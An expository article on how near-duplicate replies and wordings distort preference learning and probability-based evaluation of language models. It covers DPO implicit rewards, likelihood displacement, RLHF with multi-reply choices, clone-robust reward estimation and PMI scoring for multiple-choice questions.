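Researchers call τ log(π(y)/π0(y)) the implicit reward of a reply. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) presents the implicit reward's alignment with the policy throughout training as an advantage. The two are aligned by definition, because the policy determines the implicit reward, but the implicit reward may still disagree with what people prefer. Xu and colleagues show that DPO can end up favouring the less popular kind of reply when people choose among more than two.

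The log ratio equals the reward, up to a constant, only at the optimum of the penalised objective. In the earlier case where A and B start at 40% each, π equals π0 at the first step, so the penalty has no effect and b's score still rises three times as fast as the score of each of A's buttons. If training stops early, b has a higher log ratio than a1 even though they earn the same reward. The log ratio of a reply that the policy almost never samples is even harder to interpret, because it may only reflect how training on other replies changed the shared weights.

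DPO has a related problem with limited data. If each pair appears with just one label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log ratios widens, so the size of the gap depends partly on how long training lasts. The loss also depends only on that gap. If y⁺ falls from 50% to 10% while y⁻ falls from 25% to 0.1%, the gap widens from 0 to 3.9τ and the loss improves, but the total probability of all other replies rises from 25% to about 90%. The pair doesn't determine which of those other replies should gain.

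### When the preferred reply becomes less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for this fall in the probability of preferred replies. Several groups had already noticed it, and Razin and colleagues investigated where the probability went. They prompted models to say, in one token, whether they agreed with a statement. After fine-tuning three small models on the preferred answers, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows some of the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

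| Model | Preferred and rejected answer | Probability of the preferred answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | include "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | include several spellings of "yes" |

In the first row, the gains went to versions of "yes" that begin with a lowercase letter or a space, which are other encodings of the preferred answer. Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign. A reader who looked only at the token "Yes" would see its implicit reward fall to about −3.5τ and might conclude that training had discouraged agreement. Adding up the probabilities of all the spellings would correct this mistake. It wouldn't help in the other two rows, where the gains went to answers with the opposite meaning, a displacement that Razin and colleagues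 call catastrophic.

In their explanation, each token has a vector, and the token's score depends on how well that vector aligns with the model's internal representation of the text so far. DPO moves this representation in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so subtracting one vector from the other removes much of what they share. The remaining direction may align better with "Yes" than with "No".

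The same thing can happen with full replies. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a test set fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing training pairs whose two replies had similar internal representations prevented this, and worked better than adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred replies. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that chosen and rejected replies also became less likely on test data, so displacement isn't limited to the training examples.

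### Do implicit rewards rank replies correctly?

Even if the probabilities of both replies fall, their implicit rewards could still be in the right order. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing implicit reward models with explicit ones, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of the whole reply. They trained both kinds on the same data, with the same loss and starting network.

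In one experiment, models were trained to prefer four replies that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both the explicit and the implicit models ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had led the implicit models to rank paraphrases that disagreed above those that agreed.

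Razin and colleagues trace this to how an update spreads from one reply to another. In their analysis, raising the probability of the preferred reply also raises that of an unseen reply where the two share tokens. But it can lower the unseen reply's probability where that reply uses a different token that would also be likely in the same place, such as a synonym. A paraphrase of the preferred reply may therefore lose implicit reward, just as pressing a1 lowered the scores of A's other buttons. An explicit model has no such competition between tokens, and it tends to represent similar meanings in similar ways internally.

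The effect was less extreme with ordinary training data. The table gives average accuracy over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test replies | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind as in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same kind as in training | 97.1% | 97.2% |
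| Maths | Maths from another test set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The maths results fit the explanation well, since the accuracy of implicit rewards fell almost to chance on another set of maths problems. The chat results are less clear. Implicit rewards were less accurate than explicit ones on paraphrases and translations, but they were also less accurate before the wording changed, and the accuracy of the explicit models fell by more points. Implicit rewards also did better than explicit ones when models trained on chat judged maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave this result for future work to explain.

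*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, gives a similarly low figure. A Llama model trained with DPO ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 70.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an explicit reward model. This comparison is weaker evidence about the type of reward, because the two models also differ in their starting network and training data.

A policy's implicit reward can distinguish good replies from bad ones even if the policy rarely generates good ones. Razin and colleagues trained a model to tell whether a list of points formed a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Its implicit reward was right on 99.3% of new examples, although the model never produced a correct cycle. Implicit reward is based on the log ratio, so it rises when correct replies become more likely relative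 to the reference, even if they remain rare. If a class of replies starts at one in a million and its probability triples, its implicit reward rises by 1.1τ, but its raw probability is still too low to show the preference.

### Choosing the reference policy optimally

The penalised policy depends on the encoding only through its reference policy, so a reference policy that ignored duplicates would solve much of the problem. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) presents an economic model in which such a reference arises without anyone grouping the options. The person choosing doesn't know each option's exact payoff, but she has beliefs about which payoffs are likely. Before choosing, she can investigate as much or as little as she likes, at a cost.

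The cost is τ for each unit of information (Matějka and McKay write λ). They measure information by how far her choice probabilities, once the payoffs are fixed, differ on average from her overall choice probabilities. This measure is an average KL divergence, so the best strategy has a familiar form:

P(a | v) ∝ P0(a) exp(v(a)/τ)

Here v(a) is the payoff of option a, and P0(a) is how often she chooses a on average over all the payoffs she considers possible. P0 acts as the reference policy, but she chooses it too. The best P0 maximises the expected value of

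τ log Σ P0(a) exp(v(a)/τ)

Suppose she knows in advance that a1, a2 and a3 always give the same reward. They then affect this sum only through their total, P0(a1) + P0(a2) + P0(a3), and a fourth button for A would add another term to that total. The best total is therefore the same however many buttons A has, and she can divide it among them in any way. For example, suppose A's reward is 1 and B's is 0, or the reverse, with equal chance. The best P0 then assigns each outcome a probability of 1/2, and at τ = 1 she picks the better outcome 73% of the time, whether A has one button or 35.

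Options can also be partly alike. Matějka and McKay give an example with two buses, each equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and a train that is always worth 1/2. If the buses always have the same value, the traveler takes a bus half the time. If one bus is worth 1 whenever the other is worth 0, she never takes the train, because it's worth finding out which bus is better. Between these cases, the buses count as more alike the more often their values match. Unlike a nested logit model, their model doesn't need predefined groups of options.

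### The costs of an optimal reference

This works only if the chooser knows beforehand that the duplicates are equal. If the four buttons look the same to her and might all pay different amounts, the best P0 is uniform over buttons. Her choices then follow ordinary softmax, even if three of the buttons turn out to do the same thing.

The model also counts two options as duplicates if their payoffs always match, which may not be the right criterion. If A and B are duplicates in this sense, any split between them is optimal. A similar problem arises if the agent already knows all the payoffs. She can then set P0 to choose the best option every time without a penalty, because she has no information to gather. If two options tie for best, the model doesn't determine how often she picks each.

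The best P0 can also be zero for some options. She then never chooses them, even in situations where they would give the highest reward, because those situations are too rare to be worth checking for.

Adding a new option can even make an old one more likely. In an example from Matějka and McKay, option 1 pays 0 in the first state of the world and 1 in the second, while option 2 always pays 1/2. If the first state is likely enough, a decision maker takes option 2 without investigating. Option 3 pays a large amount in the first state and loses the same amount in the second. Adding it gives her a reason to find out which state she is in, and if it's the second, she may take option 1. Designers who used this model would have to work out the reference policy again whenever they added an action.

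The formula also depends on measuring information with Shannon entropy, a measure of randomness. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for given prior beliefs, other information costs can produce the choice probabilities of any model that adds random errors to fixed utilities.

### Learning a prior over actions

In reinforcement learning, designers replace the uniform reference policy with an action prior, a single distribution over actions that the agent learns and uses in every state. *A space of goals* (2021) describes the aim as adjusting the importance of actions during learning.

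In *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019) show that the best prior for a given policy is that policy's action probabilities averaged over states. The best policy for a given prior is proportional to the prior times exp(Q/τ). Their algorithm alternates between these two updates, and they prove that it converges if the estimated values of later states and the weights used to average over states stay fixed.

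In principle, this removes the effect of buttons that are duplicates in every state. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be better by 1, τ = 1, and the prior starts uniform over the four buttons. The prior probability of A falls from 75% to 71%, 67% and 64% in the first three rounds, and takes about fifteen rounds to get within a percentage point of 50%. If training stops early, A keeps some of its original advantage. The agent doesn't need to know which buttons are equivalent, because the updates affect only their total probability.

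A single prior can't correct for actions that are equivalent in only some states. "Up" has the same effect as "do nothing" below a wall but is useful elsewhere, so both actions keep some prior probability. Below the wall, standing still then has the combined prior probability of both.

The method also wouldn't have helped Baram and colleagues' agent, which had 35 copies of "Right" among its 38 actions, to find the goal for the first time. Until it does, all actions have the same value, so the policy stays equal to the prior. If the prior starts uniform over the actions, the agent keeps going right almost every time. A learned prior removes the penalty for favouring some actions overall, but this also removes the incentive to try the others.

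In longer tasks, changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits, which in turn changes the average that defines the prior. Leibfried and Grau-Moya note that standard convergence proofs don't apply directly, although earlier work found that a similar method can converge in grid worlds. They adapted the idea to continuous actions and tested it on simulated robots, where it was competitive with other methods and outperformed Soft Actor-Critic on the Ant task. These scores measure overall performance, so they don't establish whether the learned prior reduced the effect of redundant actions.

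## Learning from human choices among near-duplicate replies

When developers estimate rewards from people's choices between replies, near-duplicate replies can distort the estimates before anyone trains a policy on them.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a process in which developers fit a reward model to annotators' choices between pairs of replies before training the policy. They assume that people choose by softmax over the rewards of the replies they see, and look for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. With two replies, this is the Bradley–Terry model, and with more, it is the ordinary logit model, which assumes IIA.

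People's choices between texts don't satisfy IIA. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the messages "dog" and "cat" are guesses at someone's favourite pet, and half of the people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. Adding a third message, "feline", should divide only the cat lovers' choices, as with the pony and the two bicycles, but a logit model with equal rewards gives each message a probability of 1/3.

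### How a majority can lose

Xu and colleagues analyse the consequences in a population with two kinds of people. Some want replies of kind A, the rest want kind B, and each person picks at random among the replies of the kind they want. Suppose 60% want A, and every query shows two A replies and one B reply. Each A reply then gets 30% of the choices, and the B reply gets 40%. The logit model can match these figures only if B's reward is higher than A's by log(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29, even though fewer people want B.

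If each query shows only one reply of each kind, A gets 60% of the choices and B gets 40%. The fitted reward is then higher for A by log(3/2), or 0.41, so it ranks the two kinds correctly.

Xu and colleagues also analyse queries whose replies are sampled at random from the starting language model. Their reward model has one score for each kind of reply, and the fitted reward favours B whenever people choose A less often than its share of the replies shown. The table shows the results when 80% of the sampled replies are of kind A and 60% of people prefer A. It excludes queries whose replies are all of one kind, because they provide no information about which kind is better.

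| Replies per query | Average share of A replies | Kind with the higher fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | A |
| 3 | 60% | Neither |
| 4 | 66% | B |
| 10 | 78% | B |

The popular kind of reply needs a larger majority the more often the starting model already writes it. With four replies per query, the required majority approaches 75% as B replies become rare.

How much this changes the final policy depends on τ. A reward difference of log(4/3) in favour of B multiplies the odds of B by 4/3 at τ = 1, so a policy that starts with 80% A ends with 75%. At τ = 0.1 it multiplies the odds by about 18, and the same policy ends with 18% A. In Xu and colleagues' version, the penalty becomes weaker relative to the reward as the dataset grows, so with enough data, any reward difference in favour of B makes the policy choose B almost every time. DPO's failure with larger sets of replies, mentioned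 earlier, has the same cause.

### Treating log probability as reward

With some other training methods, near-duplicates cause problems even if every query compares just two replies. One such method, inclusive learning, aims for a language model that reflects the variety of people's preferences, so if 60% of people prefer A, the model should write A 60% of the time. The method uses the log probability of a message as its reward, so the policy is also the reward model.

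Suppose that each query pairs one A message with one B message and that there is enough data to outweigh the penalty towards the reference policy. People choose A 60% of the time, so training makes each A message 1.5 times as likely as each B message. If there are 10 equivalent A messages and n_B equivalent B messages, the class probability of A is

π(A) = 15/(15 + n_B)

This gives the intended 60% when there are 10 messages of each kind, but only 13% when there are 10 A messages and 100 B messages, even though people's choices are the same in both cases. The ratio of one A message's probability to one B message's reflects those choices, but the total probability of each kind also depends on how many messages of that kind there are, as with softmax over action values.

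Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which trains a model until the chosen reply's log probability exceeds the rejected one's by a fixed margin. Based on the theory, they expect both methods to favour long replies, though they didn't test this on a language model. An idea that takes a thousand words to express has far more equivalent wordings than one that takes ten, so a policy could express the longer idea most of the time even if most people prefer the shorter one.

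### An experiment with two and four replies

The reward learning experiment used a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote concise replies and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. The two training sets had 800 queries each. Each query in the first set contained one reply from each model, and each query in the second contained one GPT-3.5 reply and three GPT-4 replies. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators. It was told to look for a concise answer in 30% of cases and to imagine wanting to learn more in the other 70%. It chose a GPT-4 reply about 70% of the time, whether the query contained two replies or four.

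Xu and colleagues trained reward models based on PaLM 2 XXS, a small language model, and tested them on 1,000 new pairs. The model trained on pairs picked the preferred reply about 70% of the time, which is about as well as it could do, since always picking the GPT-4 reply would be right equally often. The model trained on sets of four was right less than 50% of the time and tended to give the GPT-3.5 replies higher scores.

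The logit model predicts this reversal. With four replies, the GPT-3.5 reply gets 30% of the choices and each GPT-4 reply gets about 23%, so the fitted reward should favour GPT-3.5 by log(9/7), or 0.25. With two replies, it should favour GPT-4 by log(7/3), or 0.85.

The experiment shows that the failure can occur in a real reward model, but not how common it is. Xu and colleagues say other prompts gave similar results but report results only for this one, averaged over three training runs. The researchers instructed each simulated annotator to have one of two tastes, whereas real people might care about differences among the three informative replies. Most importantly, standard training compares replies in pairs, which avoids this failure.

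But people also choose from larger sets. In an example from Xu and colleagues, software suggests several messages to a customer service agent, whose choice becomes training data. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) uses the same logit model to derive a training objective for choices from larger sets. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) also uses a logit model, and lets annotators reject all the replies in a set. It calls IIA "a tolerable approximation" in its setting, but acknowledges that correlated replies would need a different model of the errors.

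Xu and colleagues suggest that converting choices from larger sets into pairs might be more robust, though they warn that this could have other flaws. The simplest conversion, which counts the chosen reply as beating each of the others, wouldn't have helped in their experiment. Each choice of the GPT-3.5 reply would have counted as three wins over GPT-4, but each choice of a GPT-4 reply would have counted as only one win over GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 would therefore have won an average of 0.9 of these comparisons per query and GPT-4 only 0.7, which leads to the same incorrect difference of log(9/7). Asking for a full ranking would solve this if everyone who wants an informative reply ranks all three GPT-4 replies above the concise GPT-3.5 one. GPT-4 would then win 70% of its comparisons with GPT-3.5.

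### Clones in elections

Voting theorists have long studied a similar problem. In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed independence of clones as a requirement for voting rules. Candidates form a set of clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. The criterion requires that adding or removing a clone not affect whether a candidate outside the set wins, though it may affect which clone wins.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a group choosing a restaurant. A Chinese restaurant has 52% support and an Indian one has 48%. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. If its supporters split evenly, each floor gets 26%, so the Indian restaurant wins under plurality voting, where the option with the most first choices wins. The triple with two A replies and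 one B reply has the same structure.

Conitzer and colleagues argue that independence of clones matters for training chatbots because two replies to a prompt are often very similar. They add that some standard forms of RLHF implicitly use a voting rule called Borda count, which badly violates independence of clones. Under Borda count, each candidate gets a point for every other candidate that a voter ranks below it. A candidate can therefore gain when clones of a rival it usually beats are added.

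### When clones matter even with pairs

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that this can change the rewards developers learn from choices between pairs of replies. They analyse the standard estimator, which chooses the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely, with a small penalty on large rewards so that a solution always exists. At the solution, each reply's observed average win rate equals the average win rate predicted by the fitted rewards, plus a small term proportional to the reply's own reward. The predicted win rate and the added term both rise with the reply's reward, so the estimator ranks replies by their observed average win rate, as Borda count does.

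Their counterexample has three replies, x, y and z, and three groups of people: 40% of the population rank the replies x > y > z, 30% rank them z > x > y, and 30% rank them y > z > x. Each person picks the better of two neighbouring replies in their ranking ten times as often as the worse one. The table gives each reply's win rates and their total, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. The last column is for a dataset that also contains an exact copy of z.

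| Reply | Against x | Against y | Against z | Total | Total with a copy of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 50% | 64% | 45% | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| y | 36% | 50% | 64% | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| z | 55% | 36% | 50% | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Reply x has the highest reward at first, but y overtakes it when a copy of z is added. Reply y usually beats z, while x narrowly loses to z, so counting z twice benefits y. Nobody's opinion has changed, and more data wouldn't help because the win rates are already exact.

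This failure depends on people disagreeing in a way that no single set of rewards can fit. Here most people prefer x to y, most prefer y to z and most prefer z to x, so the fitted rewards depend on how many comparisons of each kind there are. In Xu and colleagues' population with two kinds of people, a single reward difference of log(3/2) fits every comparison between an A reply and a B reply, so extra copies of A don't change the fitted rewards, apart from any slight effect of the penalty.

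### Weighting replies by how unusual they are

Developers could merge exact copies before fitting the rewards, but two language model replies are rarely identical. Procaccia and colleagues define approximate clones to cover replies that are nearly the same. They represent each reply by a list of numbers, such as an embedding (a language model's numerical summary of a text), and assume that replies with similar numbers have similar rewards for every annotator. An estimator is robust to approximate clones if adding a reply close enough to an existing one gives the two nearly equal rewards and changes the existing replies' rewards by as little as we like. This is stronger than Tideman's requirement because it limits changes to all the rewards, not just to the choice of winner.

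Their solution gives each reply a weight equal to the share of the space of possible replies that is closer to it than to any other reply in the dataset. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two replies' weights. Suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1 and the dataset contains replies at three of its corners:

| Position of reply | Weight with three replies | Weight after adding a near-duplicate |
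|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | not in dataset | 0.395 |

The new reply takes most of its weight from its neighbour at (1, 1). The two near-duplicates have a combined weight of 0.42, close to the 0.375 that (1, 1) had alone, and this total gets closer to 0.375 as the two replies become more similar. In the counterexample, if x, y and z had equal weights, an exact copy of z would share z's weight and x would stay ahead.

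Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted estimator is robust to approximate clones. The proof assumes that the dataset compares every pair of replies and that the win rates match those of the whole population. In practice, as they note, each reply may appear in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar replies so that each group has more data, but someone would again have to decide which replies belong together.

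The weights also depend on how the embedding represents replies. Each weight is a volume in the embedding space, so stretching part of that space would change the weights, just as describing the throttle by its square root changed the policy's probabilities. An unusual reply gets a large weight because few other replies are near it, whether or not anyone would want it.

To illustrate the method, they asked GPT-4o mini for descriptions of Paris that focused on romance, art or food, and had the same model play three types of annotator. As in the counterexample, the types made up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population, and their rankings formed a cycle, with romance, art and food in the roles of x, y and z. They built two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each, one with these three topics and one that added "restaurants", a near-duplicate of food. With the standard estimator, adding restaurants changed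 the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art, as the theory predicts. With the weighted estimator, each topic's average reward stayed roughly the same.

Procaccia and colleagues present this as one case where clones cause a problem, not as evidence that such cases are common. They chose the topics and the annotators' tastes, and they note that a plain request to describe Paris may not produce such distinct categories. They evaluated only the reward models and did not train a language model on the rewards.

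Robustness to clones doesn't ensure that rewards measure the strength of people's preferences. Procaccia and colleagues prove that when people disagree, no method can always recover the average reward from pairwise choices. For example, suppose people choose reply b over reply a two thirds of the time. Everyone might value b more than a by log 2, or 0.69. The same choices would also result if half of them valued b more by 4.61 and the other half valued it less by 0.65, in which case people value b more by 1.98 on average.

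### Learning which replies are alike

A reward model could instead account for how similarity between replies affects people's choices, for example by using a nested logit model rather than an ordinary one. Pitis says he knows of no work that has developed RLHF with nested logit preferences.

The earlier triple shows what such a model would have to learn. If the two A replies form a nest with parameter λ, the difference in reward that fits the choices is

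r_A − r_B = log(3/2) − λ log 2

At λ = 1, the difference is the ordinary logit result, which favours B by log(4/3). Below λ ≈ 0.58 it favours A, and at λ = 0 it equals log(3/2), the difference found from pairs. The choices from this triple fit any value of λ equally well, so they can't establish which kind of reply people prefer. Adding queries with one A reply and two B replies would show which they prefer. If 60% of people still choose A, and the B replies have a nest with the same λ, only λ = 0 fits both sets of choices.

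Choices between pairs can't reveal which replies are duplicates. In the pet example, people choose evenly between any two of "dog", "cat" and "feline", as they would if the three were unrelated and equally popular. The duplication is visible only when people choose among all three, because "dog" then gets half of the choices instead of a third.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove a general result of this kind for a correlated probit model, in which the random errors for similar replies can be correlated. Pairwise choices are not enough to learn these correlations, but choices of the best of three replies are, and the paper gives an efficient method for estimating the model. Choices among more than two replies can therefore show which replies people treat as the same, even though they mislead an ordinary logit model.

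## Comparing answers by the probability of their wording

Researchers also compare answers without training anything, by checking which of two strings a language model is more likely to write. If "Canberra" is more probable than "Sydney" after a question about Australia's capital, they may conclude that the model believes Canberra is the capital. With opinions or recommendations, they may conclude that the model prefers the more probable string.

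A string's probability is a product over its tokens. With x for the prompt,

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose a model starts its answer with "Canberra" 60% of the time and with "It" 20% of the time. The model follows "It" with "'s" half the time, and "It's" with "Canberra" 90% of the time. The string "It's Canberra" then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09, although it gives the same answer as "Canberra", which has a probability of 0.6.

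Adding tokens to a string can't make it more probable, because the string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and none of those is above 1. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a combined probability of about 0.001. Rare words also lower the product, regardless of what the string means.

The number of paraphrases matters too. If y can express only one meaning, m, then

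P(y | x) = P(m | x) × P(y | m, x)

A string's probability is the class probability of its meaning multiplied by the share of it that goes to this particular wording. If a meaning has n equally common wordings, each gets a share of 1/n. The log odds of two strings therefore contain a term log(n₂/n₁), which lowers the odds of the string whose meaning has more wordings. Extra wordings reduce the probability of the one being scored, whereas under softmax over action values, extra encodings raise an outcome's class probability.

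### Pairs of nearly identical sentences

Comparing sentences that differ in only one detail keeps most of these influences constant. Linguists test a model's grammar with minimal pairs, such as "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge", and count how often the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses this comparison to test whether a model follows a norm of standard Ukrainian, and separately tests whether the model knows the norm by prompting it to say which sentence is correct.

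Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why minimal pairs can work. In their account, a sentence's probability depends on how likely people are to express its message, m, and on whether they make a mistake in doing so. Let s be the correct sentence for the message, s′ a version with one mistake, and ε the small probability of a mistake. Then, approximately,

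log P(s) = log P(m)
log P(s′) = log P(m) + log ε + a constant

When a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence have the same message, subtracting one log probability from the other cancels the message's contribution and leaves only the effect of the mistake. This fails if the messages differ. For example, the older model GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", because people seldom write about several moons.

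Hu and colleagues tested the account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As it predicts, the two log probabilities in a pair were strongly correlated, and the correlation was generally weaker for pairs that were less similar in meaning. The models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in about 80% of pairs. When the researchers pooled all the English sentences, a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after averaging over length or adjusting for word frequency. Guessing would give 50%. We should expect this overlap if messages vary much more in probability than mistakes do, though critics had argued that it makes probability a poor measure of grammar.

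The account allows only one correct sentence for each message. It treats "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" as different messages, so by definition a message's probability is never split between paraphrases. The argument for minimal pairs therefore doesn't extend to answers that are worded quite differently.

Tests of social bias also use paired sentences, such as "The doctor said he was late" and "The doctor said she was late". Both are grammatical, and their messages differ on purpose, so P(m) doesn't cancel. Suppose "he" is three times as likely as "she" after "The doctor said", but also 1.5 times as likely after "The neighbour said". Then only a factor of two is specific to doctors, and the rest reflects how often people write "he" in sentences of this kind.

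### The whirlpool bath

Multiple-choice questions rarely offer such closely matched options. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?", with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A person picks the whirlpool bath because it is the only sensible option. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and much of it goes to "Bathtub" and "A bathtub", which are good answers but not on the list. "Whirlpool bath" may then have a lower probability than "Puddle", even if the model nearly always answers with some kind of bath.

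Holtzman and colleagues named this effect surface form competition and compared several ways of scoring an option. With ℓ for the number of tokens in y, three of them are

raw score: log P(y | x)
length average: log P(y | x) / ℓ
domain-conditional PMI: log P(y | x) − log P(y | x₀)

PMI, or pointwise mutual information, measures how much more likely one thing becomes given another. The prompt x₀ is a short phrase that suggests the kind of answer without asking the question. For CommonsenseQA, the test that includes the whirlpool bath, it is "? the answer is:". The paper uses this phrase instead of an empty prompt because the models' estimates of P(y) without any context varied wildly.

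The table shows the percentage of questions that the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, answered correctly. In the last column, the model's answer is the option with the highest log P(y | x₀), a score that ignores the question.

| Test | Raw | Length average | PMI | Question ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 | 10.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 | 16.3 |
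| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 | 56.0 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 | 36.2 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 | 43.5 |

PMI was the best method, or tied for best, on most tests at every model size. The last column suggests another reason for this. On OpenBookQA, the option that is most likely without the question is right only 10.6% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so any method that penalises such options should do well, whether or not paraphrases compete. On HellaSwag, that option is right far more often than a guess, and subtracting its log probability lowers accuracy. COPA doesn't fit this pattern, since PMI helps there even though choosing the most likely option without the question does slightly better than guessing.

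Holtzman and colleagues explain the HellaSwag result differently. Many of its wrong options are odd texts written by a language model, so the test depends on whether a continuation makes sense on its own, which is part of what PMI removes. On ARC Easy, they found that many correct answers are stock phrases, which are likely in any context.

Length averaging often helps, perhaps because tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, tend to produce tokens of roughly equal frequency. A string's length is therefore a rough guide to how improbable it is without the question. But adding tokens can raise the average while making the string less probable. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.1 each have an average log probability of −2.30, and adding two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 each raises the average to −1.20. The average also depends on how the tokenizer splits words, so length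 averaging doesn't remove the effect of encoding.

### What the PMI score cancels

Applying the earlier formula to both prompts shows what PMI measures:

P(y | x) / P(y | x₀) = [P(m | x) / P(m | x₀)] × [P(y | m, x) / P(y | m, x₀)]

The first factor is how many times more likely this meaning is after the question than after the neutral prompt, not the probability of the meaning itself. The second factor equals 1 if the model words the meaning the same way after both prompts, in which case the number of paraphrases cancels out.

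Suppose that after the question, baths of all kinds have a probability of 0.6 and puddles have a probability of 0.1. "Whirlpool bath" makes up 2% of the wordings for baths, and "puddle" makes up 80% of the wordings for puddles. After the neutral prompt, puddles have a probability of 0.002.

| Measure | Whirlpool bath | Puddle |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the meaning | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Probability of the string | 0.012 | 0.08 |
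| Ratio, if baths have 0.01 after the neutral prompt | 60 | 50 |
| Ratio, if baths have 0.02 after the neutral prompt | 30 | 50 |
| Ratio, if baths have 0.01 but the question halves the share of "whirlpool bath" | 30 | 50 |

Raw scoring picks the puddle, and PMI corrects this in the third row. In the fourth row, PMI fully cancels the effect of wording but picks the puddle because baths were already a more likely answer before the question. In the last row, the question changes how the model refers to baths. For example, a question in simple language might make "bath" more likely and "whirlpool bath" less likely. A ratio of PMI scores therefore doesn't give the odds of two meanings, even when the scores rank them correctly.

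The first factor can still be the right one for an exam. By Bayes' rule, the ratio P(y | x)/P(y | x₀) ranks the options by how probable each makes the question, which is the correct ranking if every option was equally likely to be right beforehand. *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) illustrates this with the question "Who barks?" and the options "dog" and "cat". A model might answer "dog" 30% of the time, "puppy" 30% and "cat" 40%, so "cat" has the highest raw score. If we instead treat "dog" and "cat" as equally likely beforehand and compare how probable each makes the question, the probability of "puppy" no longer matters.

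Treating the options as equally likely in advance may remove the preference we want to measure. Suppose a model recommends trains to nearly everyone who asks how to travel. The neutral prompt "The best way to travel is" will then also make "by train" likely, so PMI removes most of this preference along with the effects of wording. The log ratio to a reference policy has the same limitation, though its baseline is an earlier version of the model rather than the same model with a different prompt.

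### Scoring the question instead of the answer

Holtzman and colleagues tested whether competition caused the errors by reversing the questions in COPA. One question asks whether "The bar closed because" is more likely to continue with "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". In the reversed version, the model reads "It was crowded so" or "It was 3 AM so", and the researchers compare the probability of "the bar closed" after each. They score the same string both times, so its paraphrases reduce its probability in both cases.

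In this example, GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" the higher raw probability, but "3 AM" scored higher in the reversed version and under PMI. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" also lowered the option's log probability from about −16 to −20, making the string about 55 times less likely with almost no change in meaning. In the reversed version, the log probability stayed at about −12.

The results for the whole test are less convincing. Raw scoring, length averaging and PMI must have identical accuracy on reversed COPA because all three rank the contexts of a fixed string in the same way. If competition had been lowering raw scoring's accuracy, reversing the questions should have raised it. But accuracy rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the largest, which went from 85.2% to 83.6%.

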